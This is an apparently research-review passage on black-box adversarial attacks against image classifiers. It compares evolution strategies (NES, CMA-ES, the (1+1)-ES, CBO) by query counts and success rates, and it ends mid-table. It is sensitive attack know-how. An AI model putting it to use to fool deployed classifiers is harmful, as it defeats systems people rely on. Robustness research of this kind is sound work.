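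This factor of 4 does not depend on the size of the image. The white-box advantage is √(2d/π) and the cosine is about √(m/d), so their product is about √(2m/π). A larger image makes the estimate less accurate but also gives the attacker more values to change. Under an ℓ2 budget, having more values to change does not make up for the less accurate estimate, because the gain from a step of fixed length is proportional to the cosine.

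The 2017 experiments fit this account loosely. With ε = 0.05, targeted attacks took a mean of 4,910 queries on CIFAR-10 and 24,780 on ImageNet. The ImageNet images had 87 times as many pixel values, but the attacks needed only five times as many queries. The networks and the numbers of classes also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

Summing the estimates from successive steps also improves accuracy, because their errors point in different random directions while their useful parts all point along the gradient. If the gradient stayed fixed, the sum of T estimates would be as accurate as a single estimate from T times as many directions. Over the 231 populations of the median Inception v3 attack, the cosine between the summed estimate and the gradient would rise from 0.010 to 0.145.

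PGD achieves only part of this gain because the gradient changes as the image moves, taking the sign discards the relative sizes of the entries, and clipping erases some of the earlier movement. Momentum helps because it adds several estimates before taking the sign. This works because the gradient changes slowly. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

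*AutoZOOM* (2018) relies even more heavily on weak steps. It uses one random direction per gradient estimate until the attack first succeeds, then uses more queries per estimate to shrink the perturbation.

An attack can succeed with a mostly random direction if its perturbation budget is large enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested this by giving a single FGSM step the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. With ε = 0.05, this step fooled Inception v3 on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. In the linear approximation, it raises the loss as much as a step one-fifth the size (0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels) with every sign correct.

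### What happens with an infinite population

The cosine approaches 1 as the population grows, and Roith and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the update itself. Let f be the function to maximise, μ the current point, ξ a standard Gaussian vector and η the learning rate. Their Proposition 2.1 assumes that the gradient of f cannot change faster than some fixed rate. If σ² = τ/η and τ is small, the average NES update is

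ησ·E[f(μ + σξ)ξ] = τ∇f(μ) + O(√(τ³/η)).

This is a gradient step of size τ plus an error that shrinks faster than the step. The proof replaces f(μ + σξ) with its linear approximation. The constant term averages to zero because ξ has mean zero, and the linear term gives σ∇f(μ).

The second half of the proposition concerns consensus hopping, a relative of consensus-based optimisation. This method minimises f by sampling points around a centre c and moving the centre to their weighted average, with weights exp(−αf) that favour low values. With search width s, where s² = τ/α, and the added assumption that the gradient of f is bounded, the infinite-population update is

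s·E[exp(−αf(c + sξ))ξ] / E[exp(−αf(c + sξ))] = −τ∇f(c) + O(√(τ³α) + √(τ³/α)).

The minus sign appears because consensus hopping minimises while NES maximises. Both are approximate gradient methods, although NES averages scores and consensus hopping averages positions. Roith and colleagues also show that, with suitably decreasing steps, both come arbitrarily close to points where the gradient is zero. Such a point need not be a successful attack, and networks with ReLU activations do not strictly meet the smoothness assumption.

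Whether the convergence result extends to finite populations remains open. Roith and colleagues say a proof would need good bounds on the variance of the estimates. The theorem is far from practice, since a cosine of 0.9 on a 224×224 image would take about 1.3 million queries per step. In their experiments, however, NES and consensus hopping performed almost identically with populations of 50. Both succeeded in every targeted attack on CIFAR-10, with a mean of 1,823 queries for NES and 1,833 for consensus hopping.

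### Searching a coarse grid

An attacker who can't make more queries can reduce how many numbers the search has to find. In a tiled attack, each random number sets the change for a block of neighbouring pixels. For a 224×224 image with three colour channels, a 50×50 grid of tiles reduces the search from 150,528 numbers to 7,500, and each tile is four or five pixels wide.

Tiling helps only if the gradient itself has coarse structure. Let a be the cosine between the full gradient and its tiled version, in which each tile holds the average of the gradient entries it covers. With k numbers to search, the cosine of the estimate becomes

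a·√(m/(m + k + 1)).

For 25 pairs and k = 7,500, the square root is 0.058, compared with 0.013 without tiles. The tiled estimate is therefore closer to the gradient's direction whenever a exceeds about 0.22. If a is 0.5, the estimate's cosine with the gradient is 0.029, more than double the value without tiles. For 7,500 randomly chosen directions, a would be about 0.22, so restricting the search to them would bring no benefit.

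Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared gradients with their tiled versions on 5,000 ImageNet images and found that neighbouring entries tend to be similar. But tiling caps the cosine at a, however many queries the attacker makes, so a coarse grid is most useful when queries are scarce.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a 50×50 grid of tiles reduced the mean number of queries by 30% to 50% on three ImageNet classifiers, without lowering the success rate. Roith and colleagues later used a 50×50 grid for untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, and NES failed against Inception v3 on 1.6% of them. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had reported that NES without tiles failed 22.2% of the time on the same architecture. The experiments also used different implementations and samples, so tiling may not account for the whole difference.

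Attacks can also choose better directions by methods other than tiling. *QEBA* searches a selected subspace that captures more of the gradient, and estimates that this raises the cosine from about 0.02 to 0.06. Dolatabadi and colleagues apply NES inside a normalizing flow, a model that converts random numbers into realistic images and can run in reverse. The attack runs the flow in reverse to convert the original image into a code, searches for a small change to that code, converts the result back into an image and enforces the pixel budget. The code has as many numbers as the image, so the search space does not shrink, but each random change to the code alters many pixels together, in patterns that follow the structure of the image. The attacker must first train the flow on similar images, but needs no gradient from the target.

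### Using past queries and other models

An attacker also doesn't need to estimate the gradient from scratch at each step, because it changes slowly between steps. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry propose an attack that carries its estimate forward and corrects it with new queries. They tested it on Inception v3 with untargeted ℓ∞ attacks and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries on images where NES succeeded |
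|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Estimate carried forward | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Estimate carried forward, with tiles | 4.6% | 703 |

Under an ℓ2 budget, carrying the estimate forward helped less, reducing the failure rate from 34.4% to 30.4%. Adding tiles lowered it to 15.5%.

A substitute model offers another source of information. Cheng and colleagues compute the gradient v of a substitute and tilt the random directions towards it:

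uᵢ = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·rᵢ,

where rᵢ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. The weight λ depends on the cosine between v and the target's gradient. The attacker doesn't know this cosine but can estimate it by comparing the slope along v with the slopes along a few random directions.

With 50 random directions on Inception v3, their formula sets λ to 1 once that cosine reaches about 0.019. The attack then uses the substitute's gradient and skips the population. The threshold is low because the random directions alone would reach a cosine of only 0.014.

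Cheng and colleagues attacked three classifiers under an ℓ2 budget equivalent to changing every pixel value by about eight grey levels. With ResNet-152 as the substitute model, success rates ranged from 97.7% to 100%. The mean query counts below include only successful attacks.

| Directions | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Random, on tiles | 910 | 372 | 429 |
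| Tilted towards the substitute's gradient | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Tilted, on tiles | 649 | 250 | 232 |

The substitute saved the largest share of queries on ResNet-50, the target whose architecture it most resembles. Its gradient was most useful early in the attack and became less accurate as the image changed, so recalculating λ throughout the attack worked better than keeping it fixed. These gains require a suitable substitute, which a pure evolution strategy does not need.

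Reusing past queries, by contrast, requires no new ones. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that the one-sided estimator is mathematically the same as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. In REINFORCE terms, L(x) is the baseline, a value subtracted from every score to reduce noise. The paper's method, ZoAR, instead uses the average of recent scores as the baseline, and it computes each estimate from the stored directions and scores of the last N populations.

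If the gradient barely changes, keeping six populations multiplies the number of directions by six and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient by about 2.4. But the old scores were measured at earlier images, so the estimate approximates an average of past gradients. Qiu and colleagues derive an error bound in which the variance falls in proportion to N, while the bias from outdated scores grows with the step size and the length of the history.

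On a small network trained on MNIST, ZoAR reduced the mean number of iterations until the attack first succeeded. Under one update rule, the mean fell from 6,530 to 3,260 with the new baseline alone, and to 1,100 when the attack also reused old queries. Under another rule, which already reduced noise, it fell from 2,330 to 856. MNIST images have only 784 pixel values, so these results don't establish how much ZoAR would reduce the number of iterations on ImageNet, where each population captures far less of the gradient.

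## Which evolution strategies are used, and how do they compare with each other?

NES moves the centre of its search but keeps the search width fixed and samples equally in all directions. Other evolution strategies also adjust the width, or learn to make larger changes in some directions than in others.

| Method | What it keeps between rounds | What it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | one candidate | position and width |
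| NES | one candidate | position |
| CMA-ES | a mean, a width and a covariance matrix | all three |
| Diagonal (or separable) CMA-ES | a mean, a width and one variance per variable | all three |
| Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) | a swarm of candidates | the position of every candidate |

### A single candidate: the (1+1)-ES

The (1+1)-ES keeps one candidate perturbation. In each round it adds random noise to the candidate, queries the model once, and keeps the new version if its score is at least as good. The name stands for one parent and one offspring.

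The one-fifth rule sets the search width. *Yet Another But More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) describes a version that doubles the width after every success and divides it by 2^¼, about 1.19, after every failure. Four failures cancel one success, so the width holds steady when one trial in five succeeds. A higher success rate suggests that the steps are too small, and the width grows.

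The noise can also be drawn from a Cauchy distribution instead of a Gaussian. About 6% of Cauchy draws exceed ten times the distribution's width, while a Gaussian almost never produces such a value. Cauchy noise therefore moves a few variables a long way and most of them only a little. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, Meunier and colleagues succeeded on 97.3% of images with Cauchy noise and 92.8% with Gaussian noise. Part of this gap probably comes from how they enforce the budget, which is to write the perturbation as ε·tanh(s) and search over s. A pixel change reaches the full ε only when s is infinite, but s = 3 already gives 99.5% of it, and large jumps reach such values sooner.

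### Learning the shape of the search: CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws each population from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance σ²C. It ranks the candidates by score and moves the mean to a weighted average of the better ones. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, give the i-th best of λ candidates a weight of log((λ + 1)/2) − log i, before scaling. With their population of 23, only the best 11 have a positive weight and affect the mean. The best candidate gets 25% of the total weight and the eleventh gets less than 1%.

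The covariance update mixes the old matrix with evidence from the successful steps:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁ppᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ.

Here yᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/σ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate, p is a running total of the mean's recent movements, and c₁ and c_μ are learning rates. If the better candidates tend to brighten two pixels together, the matrix gains a positive covariance between them, and later candidates brighten both more often. The width σ grows when the mean's successive movements point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

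CMA-ES and the (1+1)-ES use only the order of the scores, while NES uses their values. Transforming the scores without changing their order therefore has no effect on CMA-ES or the (1+1)-ES. Saturated cross-entropy weakens gradient attacks, but it does not affect these two strategies until rounding makes different scores equal.

The covariance matrix has d² entries for d variables. At four bytes per entry, it needs the following memory.

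| Search space | Variables (d) | Full matrix | Variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 9.4 million entries, 38 MB | 12 kB |
| 50×50 tiles, three colours | 7,500 | 56 million entries, 225 MB | 30 kB |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 22.7 billion entries, 91 GB | 0.6 MB |

Storing each symmetric pair of entries once would halve the memory needed for the full matrix. Computing time grows even faster than memory, because sampling requires a square root of the matrix. Meunier and colleagues call full CMA-ES "catastrophically slow" in high dimensions for this reason.

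Diagonal CMA-ES keeps only the variances, so it can learn that one pixel needs larger changes than another but not that two pixels should change together.

Even when the full covariance matrix fits in memory, the search may provide too little data to estimate it. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) gives the recommended settings for CMA-ES. For 7,500 variables, these imply a population of 30 and learning rates that add up to about 0.0000003. After 100,000 queries, less than 0.1% of the full matrix would come from the search, and the rest would still be the starting matrix. Diagonal CMA-ES has far fewer numbers to estimate, so its recommended rates are about 2,500 times higher. About 20% of each variance would come from the search after 10,000 queries, and about 90% after 100,000.

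### A drifting swarm: CBO

Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) has no central Gaussian. It keeps a swarm of candidates, called particles, and computes their weighted average c, the consensus point. The weights are those of consensus hopping, the relative of NES from the previous section, so better particles pull harder. With the settings of Roith and colleagues, each particle then moves according to

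x ← x − τ(x − c) + √τ(x − c)∘ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian noise and ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The middle term pulls the particle towards the consensus point, and the last term scatters it in proportion to its distance from that point. With their step size τ = 1.3, a value 0.02 above the consensus moves to 0.006 below it, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.023. Where the particles disagree, the search stays wide. Where they agree, the noise disappears.

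Consensus hopping removes both features. Every particle jumps straight to the consensus point, and the noise has the same fixed width for all of them.

### Genetic algorithms and differential evolution

Genetic algorithms and differential evolution also keep a population of candidates without fitting a distribution to them. A genetic algorithm builds new candidates mainly by crossover, which takes some variables from one parent and the rest from another, and then makes small random changes to them. Crossover helps if good partial solutions remain good when combined.

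Differential evolution takes the difference between two members of the population, scales it and adds it to a third. It mixes the result with an existing member and replaces that member if the mixture scores at least as well. Its step size therefore depends on the spread of the population, as in CBO, while an evolution strategy such as CMA-ES sets the step size through an explicit rule.

Meunier and colleagues tested differential evolution on the same untargeted task as the (1+1)-ES. It succeeded on 76.0% of images, compared with 99.2% for full CMA-ES and 38.2% for random search. They suggest that differential evolution converges too slowly when the best values of s lie at infinity, so the result may be due as much to the tanh formula as to the method. Differential evolution does much better in attacks that change a single pixel.

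### The comparison by Roith and colleagues

Roith and colleagues ran NES, consensus hopping and CBO on the same tasks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, they searched all 3,072 pixel values of each image and allowed 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, they searched a 50×50 grid of tiles and allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one.

They also ran diagonal CMA-ES on CIFAR-10, but took the CMA-ES results for ImageNet from Meunier and colleagues. Each cell in the table below gives the failure rate, then the mean number of queries over successful attacks. The ImageNet columns are for Inception v3.

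| Method | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.0%; 1,823 | 1.6%; 1,388 | 1.7%; 10,164 |
| Consensus hopping | 0.0%; 1,833 | 1.6%; 1,390 | 2.1%; 9,978 |
| CBO | 0.0%; 494 | 1.5%; 417 | 3.5%; 14,478 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 0.0%; 840 | 1.3%; 623 | 6.0%; 6,768 |
| Full CMA-ES | not tested | 0.8%; 630 | 0.0%; 6,662 |

For the untargeted attacks, Roith and colleagues list a diagonal CMA-ES result of 2.8% and 533 queries, from a 30×30 grid. The table above uses the original paper's 50×50 result to match the other rows.

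On CIFAR-10, CBO needed about a quarter as many queries as NES. Diagonal CMA-ES did better when the attack enforced the perturbation budget with the tanh formula, averaging 840 queries with no failures. When the attack instead let the search leave the budget and clipped each candidate before querying, the average rose to 984 queries and 0.5% of attacks failed. Clipping flattens the loss outside the budget, as it does for a gradient attack.

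CBO also needed the fewest queries on average of the three methods that Roith and colleagues ran in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. It averaged 250 on ResNet-50 and 140 on VGG-16, compared with 1,044 and 729 for NES.

CBO's lead over methods from other papers is less certain. Roith and colleagues used the margin loss for untargeted attacks, but the CMA-ES figures they quote come from attacks that used the cross-entropy. Meunier and colleagues also report results with a margin loss, computed from probabilities instead of logits. With that loss, the (1+1)-ES with Cauchy noise averaged 347 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 1.2% of images, slightly better than CBO on both measures. These figures show that a method with one candidate and no covariance matrix can match a swarm on this task, but they don't establish that the (1+1)-ES is better, because the two papers used different samples of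 images and different code.

In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the ranking on Inception v3 reversed. CBO failed about twice as often as NES and needed more queries when it succeeded, while full CMA-ES succeeded on all 1,000 images that Meunier and colleagues attacked. Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO performs worst in this harder setting, but their results on the other two classifiers support this only weakly. On ResNet-50, CBO failed on 0.9% of images, compared with 0.8% for NES and 1.4% for consensus hopping. On VGG-16, CBO failed on 0.2% of images and NES on 0.1%, but CBO needed fewer queries on average (3,591 compared with 4,662).

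### Why the ranking changes with difficulty

Chance plays a large role in easy attacks. The random search by Meunier and colleagues fooled Inception v3 on 38.2% of images, and half of those successes took five queries or fewer. They found that a single pattern of random tiles, each shifting its pixels up or down by the maximum of 0.05, often changes the predicted label.

CBO benefits from starting with particles already scattered around the original image, whereas NES starts at the original image and has to move away from it step by step. On VGG-16, the median untargeted CBO attack took ten queries, the number of particles it evaluates in one step. The median NES attack took 154 queries, or three steps. Much of CBO's advantage there seems to come from its starting points, before the swarm reaches a consensus.

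Random noise rarely produces one chosen label out of 1,000, so a targeted attack on ImageNet depends much more on the search. Roith and colleagues illustrate a possible weakness of CBO with a small two-dimensional classifier whose target class occupied only a thin region at the edge of the perturbation budget. NES reached that region, but CBO did not.

They suggest that averaging pulls the swarm inwards. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the consensus point can change a pixel by the full ε only if every particle with nonzero weight changes it by ε in the same direction. If half the weight is on particles that raise a pixel by ε and half on particles that lower it by ε, the consensus leaves the pixel unchanged. By contrast, a gradient step can push a pixel to the limit, and the projection holds it there.

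This explanation fits the failures on Inception v3, but a targeted goal alone does not make CBO fail. CBO won easily in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under the same ℓ∞ budget, though with ten classes instead of 1,000 and fewer than half as many variables to search.

The number of queries CBO needed on Inception v3 also varied more widely. Roith and colleagues found that more of its targeted attacks finished quickly than with NES or consensus hopping, but the hard ones took longer. CBO's median of 7,800 queries was close to the 7,651 for NES, but its mean was more than 40% higher.

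Meunier and colleagues found a related pattern among the evolution strategies. The table lists success rates for four tasks, three on Inception v3 and one on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Task | (1+1)-ES, Cauchy | Diagonal CMA-ES | Full CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 97.3% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 72.1% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Untargeted, defended classifier, ε = 0.031 | 31.7% | 34.7% | 40.2% |
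| Targeted, ε = 0.05 | 83.2% | 94.0% | 100% |

The gap between the (1+1)-ES and full CMA-ES is about two percentage points on the easiest task and eight to 17 on the others, which are harder because of a smaller budget, a defence or a chosen target.

Their explanation is that easy attacks benefit from fast random exploration, while hard ones need precision. They expect a separate step size for each variable to provide some of that precision, and a full covariance matrix to provide more. Two results make this explanation doubtful. NES uses one fixed sampling width for all variables, yet it failed less often than diagonal CMA-ES in targeted attacks on Inception v3. And at the recommended learning rates, the covariance matrix in full CMA-ES would have barely changed by the time the average targeted attack ended, after about 220 generations. If the experiments used those rates, full CMA-ES behaved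 much like an evolution strategy that adapts only its mean and overall sampling width.

Another possibility is that diagonal CMA-ES adapts its variances too quickly. It estimates them from small, noisy populations, so a variance can shrink by mistake, which slows later movement in that variable. No experiment in either paper separates this effect from the others. Running the attack with full CMA-ES and a frozen covariance matrix would test this directly.

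### CMA-ES as a starting point

All the attacks discussed so far stop at the first success within a fixed budget. In *EvoGrad*, Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues (2025) instead looked for small perturbations, and CMA-ES did less well at this.

EvoGrad² trains a small neural network to predict the gradient of the function under attack. For two nearby points xᵢ and xⱼ, the predicted gradient g(xᵢ) should satisfy f(xⱼ) ≈ f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ)·(xⱼ − xᵢ), and training reduces the error in this approximation over many pairs. Each point can be paired with every other point near it, so one set of queries supplies many training pairs. EvoGrad² also corrects for curvature and uses a CMA-ES distribution to give more weight to promising points. The simpler EvoGrad omits the curvature correction.

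The attack searched over the positions of several boxes in the image and the changes to the pixels inside them, more than 30,000 variables in total. It first searched for a misclassification and then reduced the mean squared change per pixel value.

| Method | Mean squared change | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.05 | 20 minutes |
| EvoGrad | 0.001 | 6 hours |
| EvoGrad² | 0.001 | 7 hours |
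| CMA-ES, then EvoGrad | 0.001 | 3 hours |

All four reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, so CMA-ES did find misclassified images. But an error of 0.05 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 57 grey levels, and Kfir and colleagues did not consider the result satisfactory. Starting EvoGrad from the CMA-ES result reached an error of 0.001, equivalent to about eight grey levels, in half the time.

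The same pattern appeared in their tests on a standard set of synthetic functions, where CMA-ES improved faster at first and the learned gradient overtook it after about 8,000 evaluations. These results suggest that CMA-ES is better for finding a rough solution quickly, although the attack times include the time spent training EvoGrad's network and don't measure how many queries each method used.

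### CMA-ES with labels only

An attacker who sees only the model's predicted label has no confidence scores for ranking candidate images. Two recent attacks instead rank candidates by their ℓ2 distance from the original image, and add a large penalty to any candidate that the model still labels correctly.

This ranking fails if the whole population lies on one side of the decision boundary, where the label changes. For example, if every candidate has the correct label, they all receive the same penalty, and the search moves back towards the original image. The two attacks avoid this in different ways.

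EvolBA, Tajima and Ono's attack, starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies. It uses binary search to find a point on the model's decision boundary between this noise and the original image, and samples a population of candidates around that point. It gives positive weight to directions that lead to a wrong label and negative weight to those that restore the correct one, so failed candidates also help steer the search away from the correct class. After a step in the combined direction, another binary search moves the image as close to the original as the boundary allows.

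EvolBA searches all 150,528 pixel values with diagonal CMA-ES. Tajima and Ono compared it with the Boundary Attack, an older random walk along the decision boundary, and with HopSkipJump, which estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of nearby random images. They used 50 images and 30,000 queries per image. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbations.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer |
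|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolBA | 3.09 | 3.52 | 1.85 | 3.08 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.28 | 3.07 | 31.48 | 3.37 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.86 | 4.28 | 2.05 | 3.65 |

A distance of 3.09 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about two grey levels. EvolBA beat the Boundary Attack on all four models, but it beat HopSkipJump by a large margin only on Inception v3. Its advantage over HopSkipJump was small on two other models and absent on ResNet-50. The result on Inception v3 looks more like a failure of HopSkipJump than a normal difference between methods, since even the Boundary Attack came close to EvolBA there. On the other three models, HopSkipJump was ahead of EvolBA after 2,000 queries.

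EvolBA did better early on when it started from an image that combines the original with the fine detail of a fractal pattern. On Inception v3, this reduced the mean distance after 2,000 queries from 21.54 to 12.15. The benefit had disappeared by 30,000 queries.

Tuning experiments by Tajima and Ono suggest that the search width matters far more than the learned variances. On ten images, reducing the initial width from 1 to 0.001 cut the mean distance from 60.51 to 2.37. Raising the main learning rate for the variances from about 0.00009 to 0.1 cut it only slightly further, to 2.19. At the lower rate, the variances could have changed by no more than about 7% during the attack, yet the mean distance was almost as low.

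DACES, the attack by Duwe and colleagues, starts at the original image rather than from noise. It keeps the mean there and multiplies the search width by a constant in every generation until one of its 23 candidates changes the label. Diagonal CMA-ES begins to adapt normally only after that. The search therefore begins with a misclassified image close to the original, whereas an attack that starts from noise has to use queries to remove a large perturbation.

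DACES also queries the model selectively, averaging about 13 queries per generation instead of 23, which allows 80% more generations within the same budget. Duwe and colleagues report that DACES produced the smallest perturbations on average among the attacks they compared, across several ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks.

The attacks also differ in running time, which query counts don't measure. On ImageNet, DACES took an average of 25 seconds, compared with 75 seconds for the next fastest attack and 300 seconds for a label-only version of CMA-ES with one offspring per generation. A graphics processor can evaluate a whole population at once, but a method with a single offspring has to wait for each result before choosing the next image.

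## How does success depend on the size of the perturbation?

A larger perturbation budget ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack succeeds at least as often when ε increases. The model and the search method both affect how quickly the success rate rises and how much more budget an attacker needs without access to the gradient.

### Three evolution strategies at five budgets

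*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) varies ε, the limit to which every change is clipped in either direction, and keeps everything else the same. The (1+1)-ES, NES and CMA-ES attack the same ImageNet classifiers, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Each strategy searches a 32×32 grid of tiles in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, and each tile covers 7×7 pixels of the 224×224 image. The attack scores candidates by cross-entropy and stops at the first wrong label.

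The table gives the success rate of untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, then the median number of queries, with a failure counted as 10,000.

| ε (grey levels) | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (2.6) | 22.1%; 10,000 | 35.7%; 10,000 | 83.5%; 1,276 |
| 0.03 (7.7) | 48.6%; 10,000 | 71.0%; 687 | 99.6%; 335 |
| 0.05 (12.8) | 70.7%; 17 | 89.8%; 19 | 99.9%; 21 |
| 0.07 (17.9) | 86.4%; 4 | 96.6%; 3 | 100%; 3 |
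| 0.09 (23.0) | 95.3%; 2 | 98.9%; 1 | 100%; 1 |

The three strategies succeed almost equally often at ε = 0.09, but at ε = 0.01 CMA-ES succeeds nearly four times as often as the (1+1)-ES. CMA-ES fools the network on 83.5% of images at ε = 0.01. By linear interpolation between the rows, NES reaches that rate at about ε = 0.043 and the (1+1)-ES at about ε = 0.066. On this task, they therefore need perturbations about four to seven times as large as CMA-ES does for the same success rate.

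Scionis and colleagues summarise a robustness–perturbation curve by the area under it. For images that the model initially classifies correctly, this area is the average budget at which the attack first causes a misclassification. Linear interpolation between the points above gives about 2 grey levels for CMA-ES, 6 for NES and 9 for the (1+1)-ES. The (1+1)-ES figure is slightly too low because the attack still fails on about 5% of images at the largest budget.

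The medians in the bottom rows are low because random patterns often succeeded before the search began to adapt. CMA-ES draws 25 candidates before its first update, so a median of 21 queries at ε = 0.05 means that random patterns were enough for half the images. At ε = 0.09, the first pattern was enough for at least half. Qiu and colleagues also conclude that random noise is often enough at ε = 0.05 and above.

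The search makes a difference on the harder images. At a perturbation size of 0.05, successful (1+1)-ES attacks took 89 queries on average, but 29% of attacks had still not succeeded after 10,000 queries. This strategy tends to succeed almost immediately or not at all. Successful CMA-ES attacks averaged 281 queries because CMA-ES also broke images that the (1+1)-ES never did.

The three strategies ranked in the same order on the other two networks at ε = 0.05. Success rates on VGG-16 were 80.2% for the (1+1)-ES, 94.9% for NES and 100% for CMA-ES, and on Inception v3 they were 69.5%, 86.9% and 98.9%. The median number of queries on VGG-16 was three for all three strategies.

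In targeted attacks, a lucky start no longer helps. On ResNet-50, the (1+1)-ES succeeded on 6.2% of images, NES on 4.2% and CMA-ES on 77.1%. The table with these rates does not state the perturbation budget, but it is probably the 0.05 used in the main experiment. The few successful (1+1)-ES attacks now took 4,221 queries on average. The low NES rate reflects its configuration more than the method itself. Here NES evaluated one candidate at a time, whereas Roith and colleagues used populations of 50 and ten times as many queries, and failed on fewer than 1% of targeted attacks on the same architecture.

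### White-box attacks over the same range

Dong and colleagues, in the study that introduced the momentum attack, varied the perturbation budget from 1 to 40 grey levels on Inception v3. As the budget grew, the success rate of their iterative attacks soon reached 100% and stayed there. The success rate of FGSM, the single-step attack, rose at first but fell at large budgets. They attributed the fall to FGSM's linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate over a long step. The fall is a result of the attack method and is not evidence about the model's robustness, since an attacker with a large budget can take a shorter step.

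The iterative attacks moved one grey level per step, so an attack with a perturbation budget (ε) of 4 computed far fewer gradients than one with a budget of 40. The white-box curve therefore combines the effects of perturbation size and computation. When the same perturbations were transferred to ResNet-152, success grew roughly in proportion to ε, and grew faster with momentum.

Comparing white-box and black-box figures from different papers can be misleading. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) attacks an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 0.1. Accuracy drops from 81.5% to 17.1% under FGSM and to 2.0% under PGD, so about 2.5% of the correctly classified images are still classified correctly after PGD. In the other paper, CMA-ES left no images correctly classified at the smaller budget of 0.09. These results don't show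 that CMA-ES is the stronger attack, because the images may differ and the PGD run took only ten steps of 0.01, so a pixel value starting from its original level reaches the limit only if every step pushes it the same way.

Adversarial training changes the shape of the curve relating attack success to perturbation size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports 20-step PGD attacks with restarts on three Fashion-MNIST classifiers. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

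| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Against the second model, the attack's success rate rises from 15% to 90% when the perturbation budget doubles. Testing only at 0.1 would have made the two adversarially trained models look equally robust.

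*SORA* (2026) reports accuracies for a classifier trained on ten-step PGD images. Its perturbation budgets are more finely spaced and close to those of Qiu and colleagues.

| ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 5/255 | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 9/255 | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13/255 | 40.7% | 30.3% |
| 17/255 | 31.5% | 17.0% |

At a perturbation size of 3/255, a single-step attack works as well as multi-step PGD, but at 17/255 it misses about one image in seven that PGD would have broken. Accuracy falls gradually as the perturbation grows, and PGD still leaves 30% accuracy at 13/255 (about 0.05). At that same size, however, an evolution strategy that uses no gradients makes an undefended ResNet-50 misclassify nearly every image.

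### How much larger should a black-box perturbation be?

A linear model of the loss gives a first estimate. Suppose the gradient w is the same throughout the permitted region and the attack has to raise the loss by an amount G. The white-box step gains ε‖w‖₁, so it succeeds once ε reaches

ε_white = G/‖w‖₁.

Now let ρ be the alignment, or cosine, between a black-box attack's direction and the gradient. If the gradient entries are roughly Gaussian, the black-box step gains ρε‖w‖₁, and it succeeds at

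ε_black = ε_white/ρ.

The black-box curve is then the white-box curve stretched horizontally by a factor of 1/ρ. With 10,000 queries, an attacker can measure slopes along 5,000 random directions. For a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the alignment formula for NES gives ρ ≈ 0.18, so the black-box attack should need a perturbation about 5.6 times as large as the white-box attack to succeed equally often.

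A tiled search should do better. With 3,072 tile values, the same 5,000 directions give ρ ≈ 0.79a, where a is the cosine between the full gradient and its tiled version. If a is 0.5, the factor falls to about 2.5. More queries can't reduce it below 1/a, which is 2 here.

Testing the estimate requires running both kinds of attack on the same model and finding the smallest ε at which each succeeds. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) did this on CIFAR-10, with 20,000 queries for each black-box attack. Its iterative white-box attack is BIM, which is PGD without the random start. SPSA estimates gradients from random samples much as NES does, and NATTACK learns a Gaussian distribution around the image whose samples are likely to fool the model. Each cell gives the median smallest ε, then the accuracy at ε = 8/255.

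| Attack | Undefended ResNet-56 | Trained on PGD images | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (white-box) | 0.005; 21.6% | 0.039; 56.0% | 0.047; 60.9% |
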